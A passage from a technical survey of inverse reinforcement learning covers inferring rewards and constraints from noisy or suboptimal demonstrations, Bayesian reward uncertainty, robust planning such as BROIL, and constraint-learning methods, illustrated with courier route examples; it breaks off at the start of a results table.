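FLORA worked when most of the demonstrations were noisy, but not with five noisy demonstrations once the objects had moved. Xu and colleagues conclude that it filters out suboptimal behaviour. The noisy demonstrations may also have helped, since a robot that wobbles on its way to the lever still shows the order of the steps. Variety mattered as much as quality. Clean demonstrations that covered only an eighth of the usual range of positions gave a correlation of 0.17 after the objects had moved.

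With five noisy demonstrations and shifted positions, the learned score was no longer much use for telling good attempts from bad ones. A check on successful attempts alone would have missed this, because the score still rose almost perfectly over the course of those attempts.

This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one task with one kind of noise, and FLORA did unusually well on that task. With clean demonstrations, its correlation after a shift in position averaged only 0.57 across all eight simulated tasks.

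FLORA also infers less than an IRL algorithm does. The environment provides a success signal that defines the goal, and FLORA learns a function that helps the robot reach it faster. It adds this function to the success signal through potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A bad function could slow training or make it fail, but in theory it wouldn't change the goal. The results show that FLORA can learn useful guidance from noisy demonstrations when the goal is already known, but not that it could discover the goal.

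### Learning from demonstrators of known skill

Suboptimal demonstrations can make a reward easier to infer if the observer knows how suboptimal they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) studies an observer who sees one optimal demonstrator and several worse ones. A racing team, for example, might have recordings of a champion and several trainees. For each worse demonstrator $i$, the observer knows an upper limit $\xi_i$ on how far its expected return falls below the optimal demonstrator's.

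If an optimal courier always takes the street and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the street's reward could exceed the courtyard's by anything from 0 to 1. Now suppose a trainee always takes the courtyard, and the observer knows that the trainee loses at most 0.1 in reward per trip by doing so. The gap between the two rewards must then be between 0 and 0.1. If the trainee takes the courtyard only half the time and still loses at most 0.1 per trip on average, the gap could be as large as 0.2.

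Poiani and colleagues extend this to longer tasks. Let $\ell(s,a)$ be how much worse action $a$ is than the best action in state $s$. A reward fits the evidence if it makes the optimal demonstrator's policy optimal and if, from every starting state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \xi_i.$$

Losses add up over time, so repeated mistakes are more informative. If the trainee faces the same choice at every step and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, a total discounted loss of at most 0.1 limits the gap to 0.01 per step.

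The most useful suboptimal demonstrators behave very differently from the optimal one but earn almost as much reward. A demonstrator who behaves identically to the optimal one adds no information, and neither does one whose limit on lost reward is so loose that any reward function would satisfy it. Suboptimal demonstrators also reduce uncertainty only about the actions they take.

This result reduces the ambiguity about the reward that optimal behaviour leaves. But it requires an optimal demonstrator and a reliable upper limit on every other demonstrator's loss, measured on the same scale as the unknown reward. Lap times would provide such a limit only if the team knew how the driver values seconds compared with risk or wear on the car. If the limit is too low, the observer will exclude the true reward, and more demonstrations won't correct the error.

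### How many imperfect demonstrations are enough

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, calculate how many demonstrations a learner needs when the demonstrator may be suboptimal. The learner sees questions and the demonstrator's answers. It knows a list of $N$ possible rewards but not which one is correct. Its goal is to do at least as well as the demonstrator, to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible score by at most $\Delta$, the number of demonstrations needed is at most of the order of

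$$\left(\log N + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

Chakraborty and Ma prove that the $1/\epsilon^2$ term is unavoidable in the worst case. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the second bracket is 100 for an optimal demonstrator, 200 for one that falls short of optimal by 0.01, and about 10,000 for one that could be arbitrarily bad.

The term disappears if the learner may give two or more answers and is scored on the best one. The number of demonstrations needed then grows only in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, however bad the demonstrator is. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner that must choose one answer needs about 2,500 demonstrations before the majority is right 98% of the time, while a learner that may give both doesn't need to work out which is more common.

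This advantage helps with imitation but not with inferring a reward. The learner that gives both answers succeeds without finding out which is right, so someone else has to choose between them. An observer who wants to know what the demonstrator prefers has to settle on a single answer, which is harder. Halving the size of the preference roughly quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to detect it.

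## Keeping and using uncertainty about the reward

An observer with too little data to settle on one reward function can keep many candidates, give each a probability, and choose actions that do reasonably well under most of them. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) computes these probabilities. They reflect gaps in the data, but not errors in the observer's model of the demonstrator unless the observer has allowed for those errors in advance.

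### From a prior to a sample of rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that demonstrations usually contain too little information to identify a single reward function. In their four-state example, a high reward in any one of three states would explain the demonstrator's behavior.

Their method starts with a prior over rewards. An observer who knows nothing can treat all rewards between a minimum and a maximum as equally likely. If most states probably don't matter, a prior that peaks at zero makes more sense. For a task with a goal, they suggest a prior that favours extreme values, since a few states should be very good and the rest poor.

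The likelihood comes from the Boltzmann model, so the posterior is

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta Q^*_R(s,a')\big)}.$$

Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator as a constant and omit it, although it depends on $R$. Later work keeps it. Without the denominator, raising every reward by the same amount would make any record look more probable.

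Nobody can calculate this posterior for every possible reward function, so the algorithm draws a sample with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. This is a random walk through the reward functions that spends more time at the more probable ones. Their version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward function on a grid and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function.
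3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposal. If it isn't, repair it with a few planning steps.
4. Move to the proposal if it is more probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the reward functions visited along the way as the sample.

The third step saves most of the work, because a small change in the reward rarely changes the optimal policy much.

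The spread of the sample shows how much uncertainty remains after observing the record. If 90 of 100 couriers take the street, $\beta = 1$ and the prior is flat, the posterior for the difference in value between the two routes centres on about 2.20, with a standard deviation of about 0.33. With 10,000 couriers and the same proportion taking the street, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03. The values of the individual routes stay uncertain however many couriers the observer watches, because the couriers' choices depend only on the difference.

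Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the highest expected return over the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward. This holds because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging its return over reward functions gives the same result as computing its return under the average reward function. An agent that maximizes expected return can therefore ignore the posterior's spread unless it can ask questions or gather more data. For the spread to affect an agent that can do neither, the agent's objective must give bad outcomes more weight than an average does.

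They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had almost learned the optimal policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The inferred rewards and the resulting policies were closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's original algorithm. On a problem with 16 states, they also compared the sampled rewards with the real distribution of rewards that led to the same behaviour, and found the two very similar. This comparison checks the posterior's width directly, but only on one small problem.

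PolicyWalk becomes slow on large problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced the first such sampling method for continuous spaces. The method also scales better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems and captures the posterior better than AVRIL, the previous leading method for continuous states.

### More data and the wrong sign

Suppose the left-hand route at a junction is better by 1, but couriers have a habit of turning right. With $\beta = 1$ and no habit, the log-odds of going left (the logarithm of the ratio of left turns to right turns) would be 1. The habit lowers the log-odds by 1.5, to −0.5, so couriers take the better route only 38% of the time.

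An observer who doesn't know about the habit will infer a gap of about −0.5. After 100 choices, the standard error is about 0.21, and the posterior probability that the left-hand route is better is less than 1%. After 10,000 choices, the standard error is about 0.02, so the true gap of +1 is more than 70 standard errors from the estimate.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved more generally that when no available model is right, the posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest KL divergence from the real process, among those the prior allows. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show with examples that giving some prior weight to models near the closest one is not enough to ensure this. In reward inference, the closest model is the one whose reward best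 predicts the recorded behaviour, but the theorem does not guarantee that this reward is close to the true one.

At the junction, the closest model has a divergence of zero because a gap of −0.5 predicts the 38% exactly. The observer's model is therefore statistically correct, but the observer mistakes the gap for a preference when it is the sum of a preference and a habit.

The posterior can also be too narrow. Suppose 38% of all couriers prefer the left route, and an observer records 100 couriers who each take their preferred route on all of their 100 trips. If the observer treats the record as 10,000 independent choices, the reported standard error for the log-odds of going left will be 0.02. The record contains only 100 independent choices, so the correct standard error is about 0.21. The observer's 95% range would contain the right log-odds only about 16% of the time. According to *A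 comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), the real coverage of such ranges under a wrong model can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, proved a more extreme result for continuous data. Two people can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions, even if their models are as close as we like. Suppose an observer records couriers' speeds to many decimal places. Every model gives the exact recorded speeds a tiny probability. If we remove that probability from all the models except those that support some chosen conclusion, each model hardly changes, but the recorded speeds now rule out every model that doesn't support that conclusion.

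Like the misleading bicycle courier in Hong and colleagues' instability theorem, this is weak evidence about ordinary mistakes, because someone has to build the altered models around the data. Owhadi and colleagues also note that Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. Their example is a bag of 102 coins, all fair except one that always lands on heads. After ten heads in a row, the chance of having drawn that coin is 91%, and miscounting the bag by two coins barely changes the answer. Inference from a choice between two routes avoids brittleness for the same reason, though habits can still distort it.

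### Treating a written reward as evidence

People who write a reward function by hand also make mistakes, usually because they think only of the situations they expect. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward, which they call a proxy, as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer tends to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$:

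$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\tilde w$ and $w^*$ are the feature weights of the proxy and true rewards, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals of a trajectory $\xi$ that an agent following the proxy would take. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over $w^*$. One way to approximate this posterior is to run ordinary maximum entropy IRL as if the designer had given $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour the proxy produces.

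If the training environment contains no lava, every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, so the posterior for that weight stays as wide as the prior. The agent then plans for the worst case. It draws a set of weights $w_i$ from the posterior and chooses the trajectory

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(s_t).$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. In one test, the designer had not thought about lava. In another, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed on lava, and one of them indicated a target. In both tests, the cautious agent entered the lava less often than an agent that took the proxy literally.

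A harder version removed the lava feature. The agent received 50 noisy readings from each square, and the researchers fitted the proxy to readings from dirt, grass and targets. The results were about as good as before. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three known types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

Worst-case planning also needs a zero point. If the designer defines the features so that one option scores zero under every reward, the agent will choose that option unless another is better under all of them. Such zero points are usually arbitrary. In a preliminary comparison, setting the average behaviour in training to zero worked best, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

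The drawback is that the agent avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. The researchers give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that agents will need to ask the designer about such cases. The method also assumes that designers make independent random errors, so a systematic bias in how people write rewards would mislead it, as the courier's habit does.

### Safety bounds from ranked demonstrations

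Bayesian IRL has to solve a planning problem for each reward function it considers, which is impractical for tasks like video games. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which avoids this planning by using ranked demonstrations, as T-REX does. The likelihood of a reward function depends only on the total rewards it gives the two trajectories in each ranked pair, and it increases as the higher-ranked trajectory's total rises relative to the other's.

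A neural network first learns to summarise each screen of the game as 64 features, $\phi(s)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot \phi(s)$. The algorithm adds up the features of each demonstration once, so testing another set of weights takes only a few multiplications. Given 12 ranked demonstrations, it drew 100,000 sample rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have taken more than ten hours to draw a single sample.

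The weighted sum also makes policies easy to evaluate. If $\Phi_\pi$ is the expected feature total of a policy $\pi$, the policy's return under each sampled reward is $w \cdot \Phi_\pi$. The fifth percentile of these returns is a lower bound that the true return should exceed with 95% probability if the posterior is right.

Agents trained on the posterior's mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. In the racing game Enduro, training on the mean reward gave a score of 488, compared with 135 for the single most probable reward. The researchers then used the bounds to look for policies that exploit flaws in the learned reward.

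| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 95% lower bound | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, the mean reward favours long games, even when the agent survives until the emulator stops by doing nothing. The lower bound reveals this flaw. In Breakout, however, the bound is far worse for an excellent policy than for a useless one, because the best demonstration scored only 32 and the rankings contained no evidence about whether hitting the upper layers of bricks was good.

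The researchers fixed this by adding two games to the rankings. They ranked one by the excellent policy above all the demonstrations and one by the do-nothing policy below them. The excellent policy's bound rose to 289.1, and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5. The fix required someone who could tell which game was better.

Brown and colleagues also ranked games that people had played in deliberately different ways. In Beam Rider, one player moved and fired convincingly but tried not to hit any enemies. This game ranked below a genuine but poor attempt on both the mean return and the bound, even though all the games were equally long.

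These tests show that the bounds often rank policies correctly. They don't show that a 95% bound holds 95% of the time, because predicted returns and game scores are on different scales.

### Trading average return against the worst cases

A percentile shows where the worst 5% of outcomes begin, but not how bad they get. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), Brown, Niekum and Petrik therefore use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

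$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[J_R(\pi)\big] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J_R(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under $R$, and both terms use the posterior over rewards. With $\alpha = 0.95$, CVaR averages over the worst 5%. At $\lambda = 1$ the agent cares only about the average, and at $\lambda = 0$ only about the worst cases.

For example, suppose a street is certainly worth 1. A towpath that no courier has used has a 90% chance of being worth 3 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, so it is worth 1.7 on average. With $\alpha = 0.9$, its CVaR is −10. The agent takes the towpath only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.94. Below that, it takes the street, giving up 0.7 per trip on average to avoid a possible loss of 11.

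For problems with known dynamics and a limited number of states, a linear program finds the best policy efficiently. Brown and colleagues tried it on a factory with ageing machines, where replacing parts is expensive and neglecting them has a low expected cost but might be disastrous. At $\lambda = 1$, the policy never replaced parts. At $\lambda = 0$, it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ made the worst cases much less bad while lowering the average return only slightly.

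In another test, a single demonstration crossed only white squares, which left the penalty for red ones unclear. The policy again depended on the zero point for returns. When BROIL measured returns directly, even the most cautious policy took a short cut through a red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a longer route would cross more of them. When it measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the cautious policy avoided red squares entirely. BROIL beat two earlier methods on both average return and CVaR, but the test measured both metrics under the posterior that BROIL had used for planning, which gave it a large advantage.

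*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous problems with unknown dynamics. Its algorithm, PG-BROIL, scores each trial run under every sampled reward. It then adjusts the policy to raise its average score, giving extra weight to the rewards under which the policy currently does worst.

They compared PG-BROIL with methods that included Bayesian REX, which trained on the posterior's mean reward. In one task, a robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border, and learned from only three comparisons between demonstrations. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per run and spent 0.1 steps in the border, compared with 1.6 pieces and 1.2 steps for Bayesian REX. Caution did not visibly reduce the amount of rubbish collected, because the mean reward was misleading and gave the robot about as much for being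 in the white area as for picking up rubbish.

A simulated arm had to reach a target without any evidence about a region that sometimes lay in the way. The arm spent 1.7 of 200 steps in that region with PG-BROIL and 13.5 with Bayesian REX. It also spent slightly more time at the target with PG-BROIL. In the game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while no other method scored above 1.7.

The researchers reported results for the best value of $\lambda$ in each task, which was 0.8 for the rubbish task and 0.3 for Boxing. An observer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose $\lambda$ this way. Extreme caution can also make a policy worse. In a navigation task, training with $\lambda = 0$ was unstable, and the resulting policy did worse than the one for $\lambda = 0.2$ in both the average and the worst cases.

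In a version of the arm task without demonstrations, the researchers specified the uncertainty themselves. Each step in the region had an 80% chance of adding 2 to the reward and a 10% chance of subtracting 2, for an average gain of 1.4. As $\lambda$ fell, the arm entered the region less often and missed more of this expected gain.

All of this protects an agent only against possibilities the posterior includes. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety. After 10,000 choices at the junction, every reward in the sample would favour the right-hand route, so even the most cautious agent would take it.

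### Remedies for overconfidence

A tempered posterior gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)^\eta\, P(R).$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, the observer counts 10,000 choices as 100. This is the right correction for the couriers with fixed routes, and it raises the standard error from 0.02 to 0.21. Assuming a lower $\beta$ instead would change the estimated gap as well as the standard error.

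Tempering doesn't move the estimate, so it does little to correct for the habit. To bring the true gap of +1 inside the 95% range around −0.5, the observer would have to count the 10,000 choices as about seven, and would then learn almost nothing from them. Choosing $\eta$ is also hard, because the right value depends on how wrong the model is.

The observer can account for the habit by using a wider class of models, in which the log-odds are $\Delta + h$, where $\Delta$ is the preference and $h$ is an unknown habit. If the prior for $h$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the prior for $\Delta$ is flat, then after 10,000 choices the estimate of $\Delta$ is still −0.5, but its standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.02. The observer therefore thinks there is a 31% chance that the left-hand route is better.

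More choices at the same junction won't narrow this range, because they depend only on the sum of the preference and the habit. Narrowing it takes a different kind of data, such as choices between routes known to be equally good. If couriers turn left only 18% of the time there, the habit must be −1.5 and the preference at the original junction must be +1, assuming the habit is equally strong in both places. Joint inference of rewards and believed dynamics widens the model in a similar way, with false beliefs in place of the habit.

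The observer can instead use a mixture of a few specific behavioural models, though this can't help with a bias that none of them includes. Suppose the prior gives a 90% chance to no habit and a 10% chance to a habit of −1.5. Both models fit the record equally well, so after 10,000 choices there is still about a 10% chance that the gap is +1. An agent that minimises its average loss will go right, with an expected loss of 0.1 compared with 0.45 for going left. But an agent that must pick one route and judges each by its worst tenth of cases will go left, because it would lose at most 0.5 there, compared with 1 for going right.

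The observer can use predictive checks to decide when to look for a better model, by simulating new records from the posterior and comparing them with the real one. For the couriers with fixed routes, nearly every simulated courier would turn left on 28 to 48 of 100 trips, while each real courier turns left on none or all of them. This check would not detect the habit, because a gap of −0.5 predicts the share of left turns perfectly.

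Checking whether the stated uncertainty is accurate requires knowing the true reward. Researchers can simulate demonstrators with known rewards and biases, run the inference many times, and count how often the 95% range contains the true reward. At the junction, with 100 choices per run, the range would almost never contain it. *Human irrationality* reports a related test in simulation, in which a wrong model could do worse than the prior alone. With human demonstrators, researchers can run this kind of test only on rewards they have assigned.

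## Inferring constraints from demonstrations that sometimes break them

Noisy demonstrations usually make a preference look weaker than it is, but a single demonstration that violates a hard constraint can erase all the evidence for it. A learner can just as easily infer a constraint that doesn't exist, because couriers who avoid a courtyard out of habit leave the same record as couriers who obey a ban.

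### What a clean trip proves

Scobee and Sastry use the older maximum entropy model, in which the probability of a whole trajectory $\xi$ is proportional to the exponential of its reward. They assume that the observer knows the reward and that each action has only one possible outcome. A hard constraint $C$ then removes some trajectories and leaves the proportions between the others unchanged:

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \begin{cases} e^{R(\xi)}/Z(C) & \text{if } \xi \text{ respects } C,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

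Here $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all the trajectories that respect $C$. A constraint makes this sum smaller, so every trajectory that remains becomes more probable. If an unconstrained demonstrator would break $C$ with probability $p$, then $N$ demonstrations that all respect $C$ favour it over no constraint by a factor of

$$\frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid \text{no constraint})} = \left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^N.$$

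Suppose unconstrained couriers would cross the courtyard on 30% of their trips. Ten trips that avoid it favour a ban by $(1/0.7)^{10}$, or about 35 to 1. If they would cross on only 1% of trips, the same ten trips would favour a ban by 1.1 to 1.

If one of the ten couriers crosses, the likelihood of the ban is zero, even if another thousand couriers keep out. The posterior probability of the ban is then also zero, whatever the prior.

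### Allowing for couriers who ignore the rule

A noise model removes this brittleness. Suppose a different courier makes each trip, and each has a 5% chance of choosing as if the ban didn't exist. Under a ban, couriers cross on 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5% of trips and keep out on 98.5%. Each trip without a crossing multiplies the odds in favour of the ban by 0.985/0.7, or about 1.41, and each crossing divides them by 20.

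Nine clean trips and one crossing now give odds of about 1.1 to 1, so the observer has learned almost nothing. With nineteen clean trips and one crossing, the odds are about 33 to 1. The noise model weakens the evidence only slightly if nobody breaks the rule, since ten clean trips give odds of about 30 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 without it.

The 5% is itself an assumption, though. If 40% of couriers ignore the ban, crossings will occur on about 12 trips in 100. An observer who assumes 5% will then favour no ban by about 360 to 1, even though about 30 trips would have included a crossing if there were no ban. The observer could estimate the proportion of rule-breakers instead, but would then interpret any crossing rate below 30% as a partly obeyed ban, even if the real cause were a mistake in the assumed reward.

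Allowing for rule-breakers doesn't help with needlessly cautious demonstrators. If ten couriers avoid the courtyard out of habit, this observer will still favour a ban by 30 to 1. The observer has to allow for caution as well, and then the number of different people who made the trips matters. Suppose 5% of couriers never cross courtyards, whatever the rules, and everyone obeys bans. Ten clean trips by ten couriers favour a ban by about 29 to 1, but ten by the same courier favour it by only 13 to 1. More trips by that courier could never raise the odds above 20 to 1, because she may be one of the 5%.

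### Searching for constraints one at a time

A real task has many places, actions and features that a rule might forbid. Under Scobee and Sastry's model, the most likely set of constraints is the one that rules out the most predicted behaviour without ruling out any demonstration. Checking every combination would take too long, so their greedy algorithm adds one constraint at a time. In each round, it considers the candidates that appear in no demonstration and forbids the one that appears in the most predicted trajectories. It stops when the next constraint would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrated and predicted trajectories by less than a chosen threshold.

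The greedy search can miss the best combination of constraints. If it chooses two, they rule out at least 75% as much predicted behaviour as the best possible pair, and a longer list rules out at least 63% as much as the best list of the same length.

The stopping rule determines how many false constraints the algorithm accepts. In the nine-by-nine grid, the algorithm accepted more false constraints when the threshold was lower or when it had fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the inferred constraints were false even though the predictions matched the demonstrations closely, so a close match is weak evidence that the constraints are right.

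A violation can also mislead the algorithm into inferring only part of the real constraint. Suppose unconstrained couriers would leave the courtyard by its north gate on 20% of trips and by its south gate on 10%. One lost courier crosses the courtyard and leaves by the north gate. The algorithm can no longer forbid the courtyard or the north gate, but it can still forbid the south gate, and 20 trips that avoid the south gate favour forbidding it by about 8 to 1. The observer would conclude that couriers may cross the courtyard as long as they leave by the north gate.

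Removing the demonstrations that break the constraint first would prevent this, but someone has to recognise them. That is easy if a violation causes a crash, but hard if the constraint is a rule the observer doesn't know.

In the test with 16 volunteers, the algorithm made the opposite error. It detected the obstacle they were walking around but also inferred three constraints that didn't exist. Such errors could occur because people keep a wider distance than they need to, or because there were so few walkers.

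### When a neural network stores the constraint

In the neural version by Anwar and colleagues, a violation weakens a constraint instead of eliminating it. The network scores each step of a trajectory, with 1 meaning permitted. The trajectory's cost is 1 minus the product of these scores, and the agent must keep its expected cost within a very small budget.

Suppose the budget is 0.01 and the demonstrators, who are supposed to keep out of the courtyard, cross it on 5% of trips. Training raises the courtyard's score as long as the agent crosses less often than they do. The score settles at 0.8, where each crossing counts 0.2 against the budget and the agent can also cross on 5% of trips. The agent has learned to copy the violations, and the courtyard's score makes it look almost freely permitted. With a smaller budget, the score would be even closer to 1.

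Cautious demonstrators have the opposite effect. If the reward gives the agent a reason to cross but no demonstrator does, training lowers the score towards 0, whatever their reason for not crossing. The penalty that pushes scores back towards 1 helps only where this evidence is weak.

### Accidents and accepted risks

In a random environment, a demonstrator can end up somewhere forbidden without choosing to. A courier on an icy towpath might slide into the canal, for example. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, therefore replace the trajectory model with maximum causal entropy (MCE) and define a constraint as a limit on risk. For a dangerous state $x$, the demonstrator may take an action only if

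$$P(s_{t+1}=x \mid s_t, a_t) \le \psi(x).$$

A courier who falls in hasn't necessarily broken this constraint. Only choosing an action with too high a chance of falling in breaks it.

The observer usually doesn't know the limit $\psi(x)$. A stricter limit rules out more behaviour, so maximum likelihood selects the strictest one that no demonstration breaks. This is the highest risk any demonstrator took, unless some states make a higher risk unavoidable. Accidents no longer ruin the inference, but one reckless demonstrator still does. If 99 couriers never accept more than a 2% chance of falling in and one accepts 20%, the inferred limit is 20%.

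If every courier is more careful than the rule requires, the inferred limit will be too strict. A small sample can have the same effect, because it may not include anyone who went right up to the real limit.

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations from a noisily optimal agent in a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a wrong direction. The first five constraints the algorithm chose were real, but the sixth was a false one on the edge of the area the demonstrators had visited, and it missed real constraints outside that area. The likelihood improved little after the fourth constraint, so a stopping rule could have prevented the mistake. The risk tolerance was set to its true value of 0.25 for every candidate constraint, so this test doesn't measure how well the method estimates it.

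### Limits that hold on average

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) infers soft constraints, which have to hold only on average. Its method repeats two steps. It finds the best policy under the current costs and adds it to a collection of earlier policies. Then it raises the costs of what those policies do, while trying to keep the demonstrators' average cost within a fixed budget. An idealised version is guaranteed to reach the demonstrators' behaviour if only one policy is optimal. The practical version loses this guarantee because it replaces a difficult optimisation with a simpler one.

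The budget allows for some violations. Suppose it is 0.1 and the couriers cross the courtyard on 5% of trips. Even at the maximum cost of 1 per crossing, their average cost is 0.05, so the method can still assign the courtyard that maximum. If they cross on 20% of trips, the cost per crossing can't exceed 0.5.

However, the choice of budget affects the result. Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget in advance, arguing that multiplying it and the costs by the same number gives an equivalent constraint. That is true if costs can take any value, but their network only produces costs between 0 and 1. Even at the maximum cost of 1, a budget of 0.1 lets an agent cross on 10% of trips, twice as often as the demonstrators did.

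Soft constraints also allow some behavior that would violate a hard constraint. If couriers cross the courtyard on 5% of trips, they may be breaking an absolute ban or using a small allowance, and we can't tell which from the crossing rate alone. An agent that learned the ban with a noise model would never cross, while one that learned the allowance would cross whenever its budget permitted. This difference may not matter much for a courtyard, but it does matter for a rule like stopping at red lights.

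Needlessly cautious demonstrators remain a problem. Gaurav and colleagues expect that their method would learn different constraints from suboptimal demonstrations, ones that make those demonstrations optimal.

Gaurav and colleagues compared their method with Anwar and colleagues' on four simulated tasks, two on grids and two that involved balancing a pole on a cart. The mean squared error of the learned costs ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 for their method and from 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues', although Gaurav and colleagues note that Anwar and colleagues' method may need more careful tuning for each constraint. They also tested their own method on slippery grids, where a little noise in the demonstrations improved the inferred constraint and a lot of noise made it worse.

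*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses maximum causal entropy (MCE) to learn soft constraints as penalties on the reward. For example, if couriers who would otherwise cross a restricted area on 30% of trips cross it on only 5%, the inferred penalty is about 2.10. If they never crossed, the penalty would grow indefinitely. Occasional violations in the demonstrations therefore lower the penalty gradually, but an agent trained with it will still cross if the gain outweighs the penalty.

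### Measuring errors in a constraint

Researchers often judge an inferred constraint by training an agent to respect it, then measuring the agent's violation rate and feasible reward. The violation rate is the probability that the agent breaks the real constraint during a trajectory. The feasible reward is the reward the agent collects before breaking any constraint. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, an agent that never moves may have a violation rate of zero.

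Where researchers know the truly forbidden region $C^*$, they can also compare it directly with the inferred region $\hat C$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat C \cap C^*|}{|\hat C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat C \cap C^*|}{|C^*|}.$$

If a rule forbids four squares and an observer infers ten forbidden squares, including three of those four, the precision is 30% and the recall is 75%. Low precision means the observer has invented constraints, and low recall means the observer has missed real ones.

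Learned constraints can have low precision without it showing in the agent's behaviour. Anwar and colleagues first tested constraints on the four-legged robot they had learned them from, where their method and an adversarial imitation method did equally well. They then transferred the constraints to a different robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. With the imitation method's constraints, these robots never broke the real constraint, but they earned even less reward than a robot trained without constraints. The imitation method had forbidden far too much, which didn't hurt performance until a robot needed to move differently.

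Low precision isn't always a sign of error, however. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues, with theory and experiments, that these methods recover the backward reachable tube, which includes both failures and the states from which failure is unavoidable. Researchers usually assume that the methods recover only the failures. For example, a careful driver avoids hitting a wall and also avoids being two metres from it at 100 km/h. A method that learns to forbid both has low precision if only the crash counts as forbidden, even though the larger region is correct for that car.

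The violation rate can also be high because of a problem in training, even when the observer has inferred the constraint perfectly. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that common training methods don't guarantee that an agent will respect the constraint it is given.

### How well the methods work

Liu and colleagues compared four methods on five simulated robots and a highway driving task with two constraints. They trained demonstrators with access to the real constraint and, for the main tests, discarded any demonstrations that broke it.

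One method, BC2L, trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour. GACL adapts adversarial imitation and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever it infers a constraint. MECL is the maximum entropy approach of Anwar and colleagues. VICRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced, keeps a distribution over possible constraints instead of a single estimate.

The table gives the violation rate, followed by the average feasible reward. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

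| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
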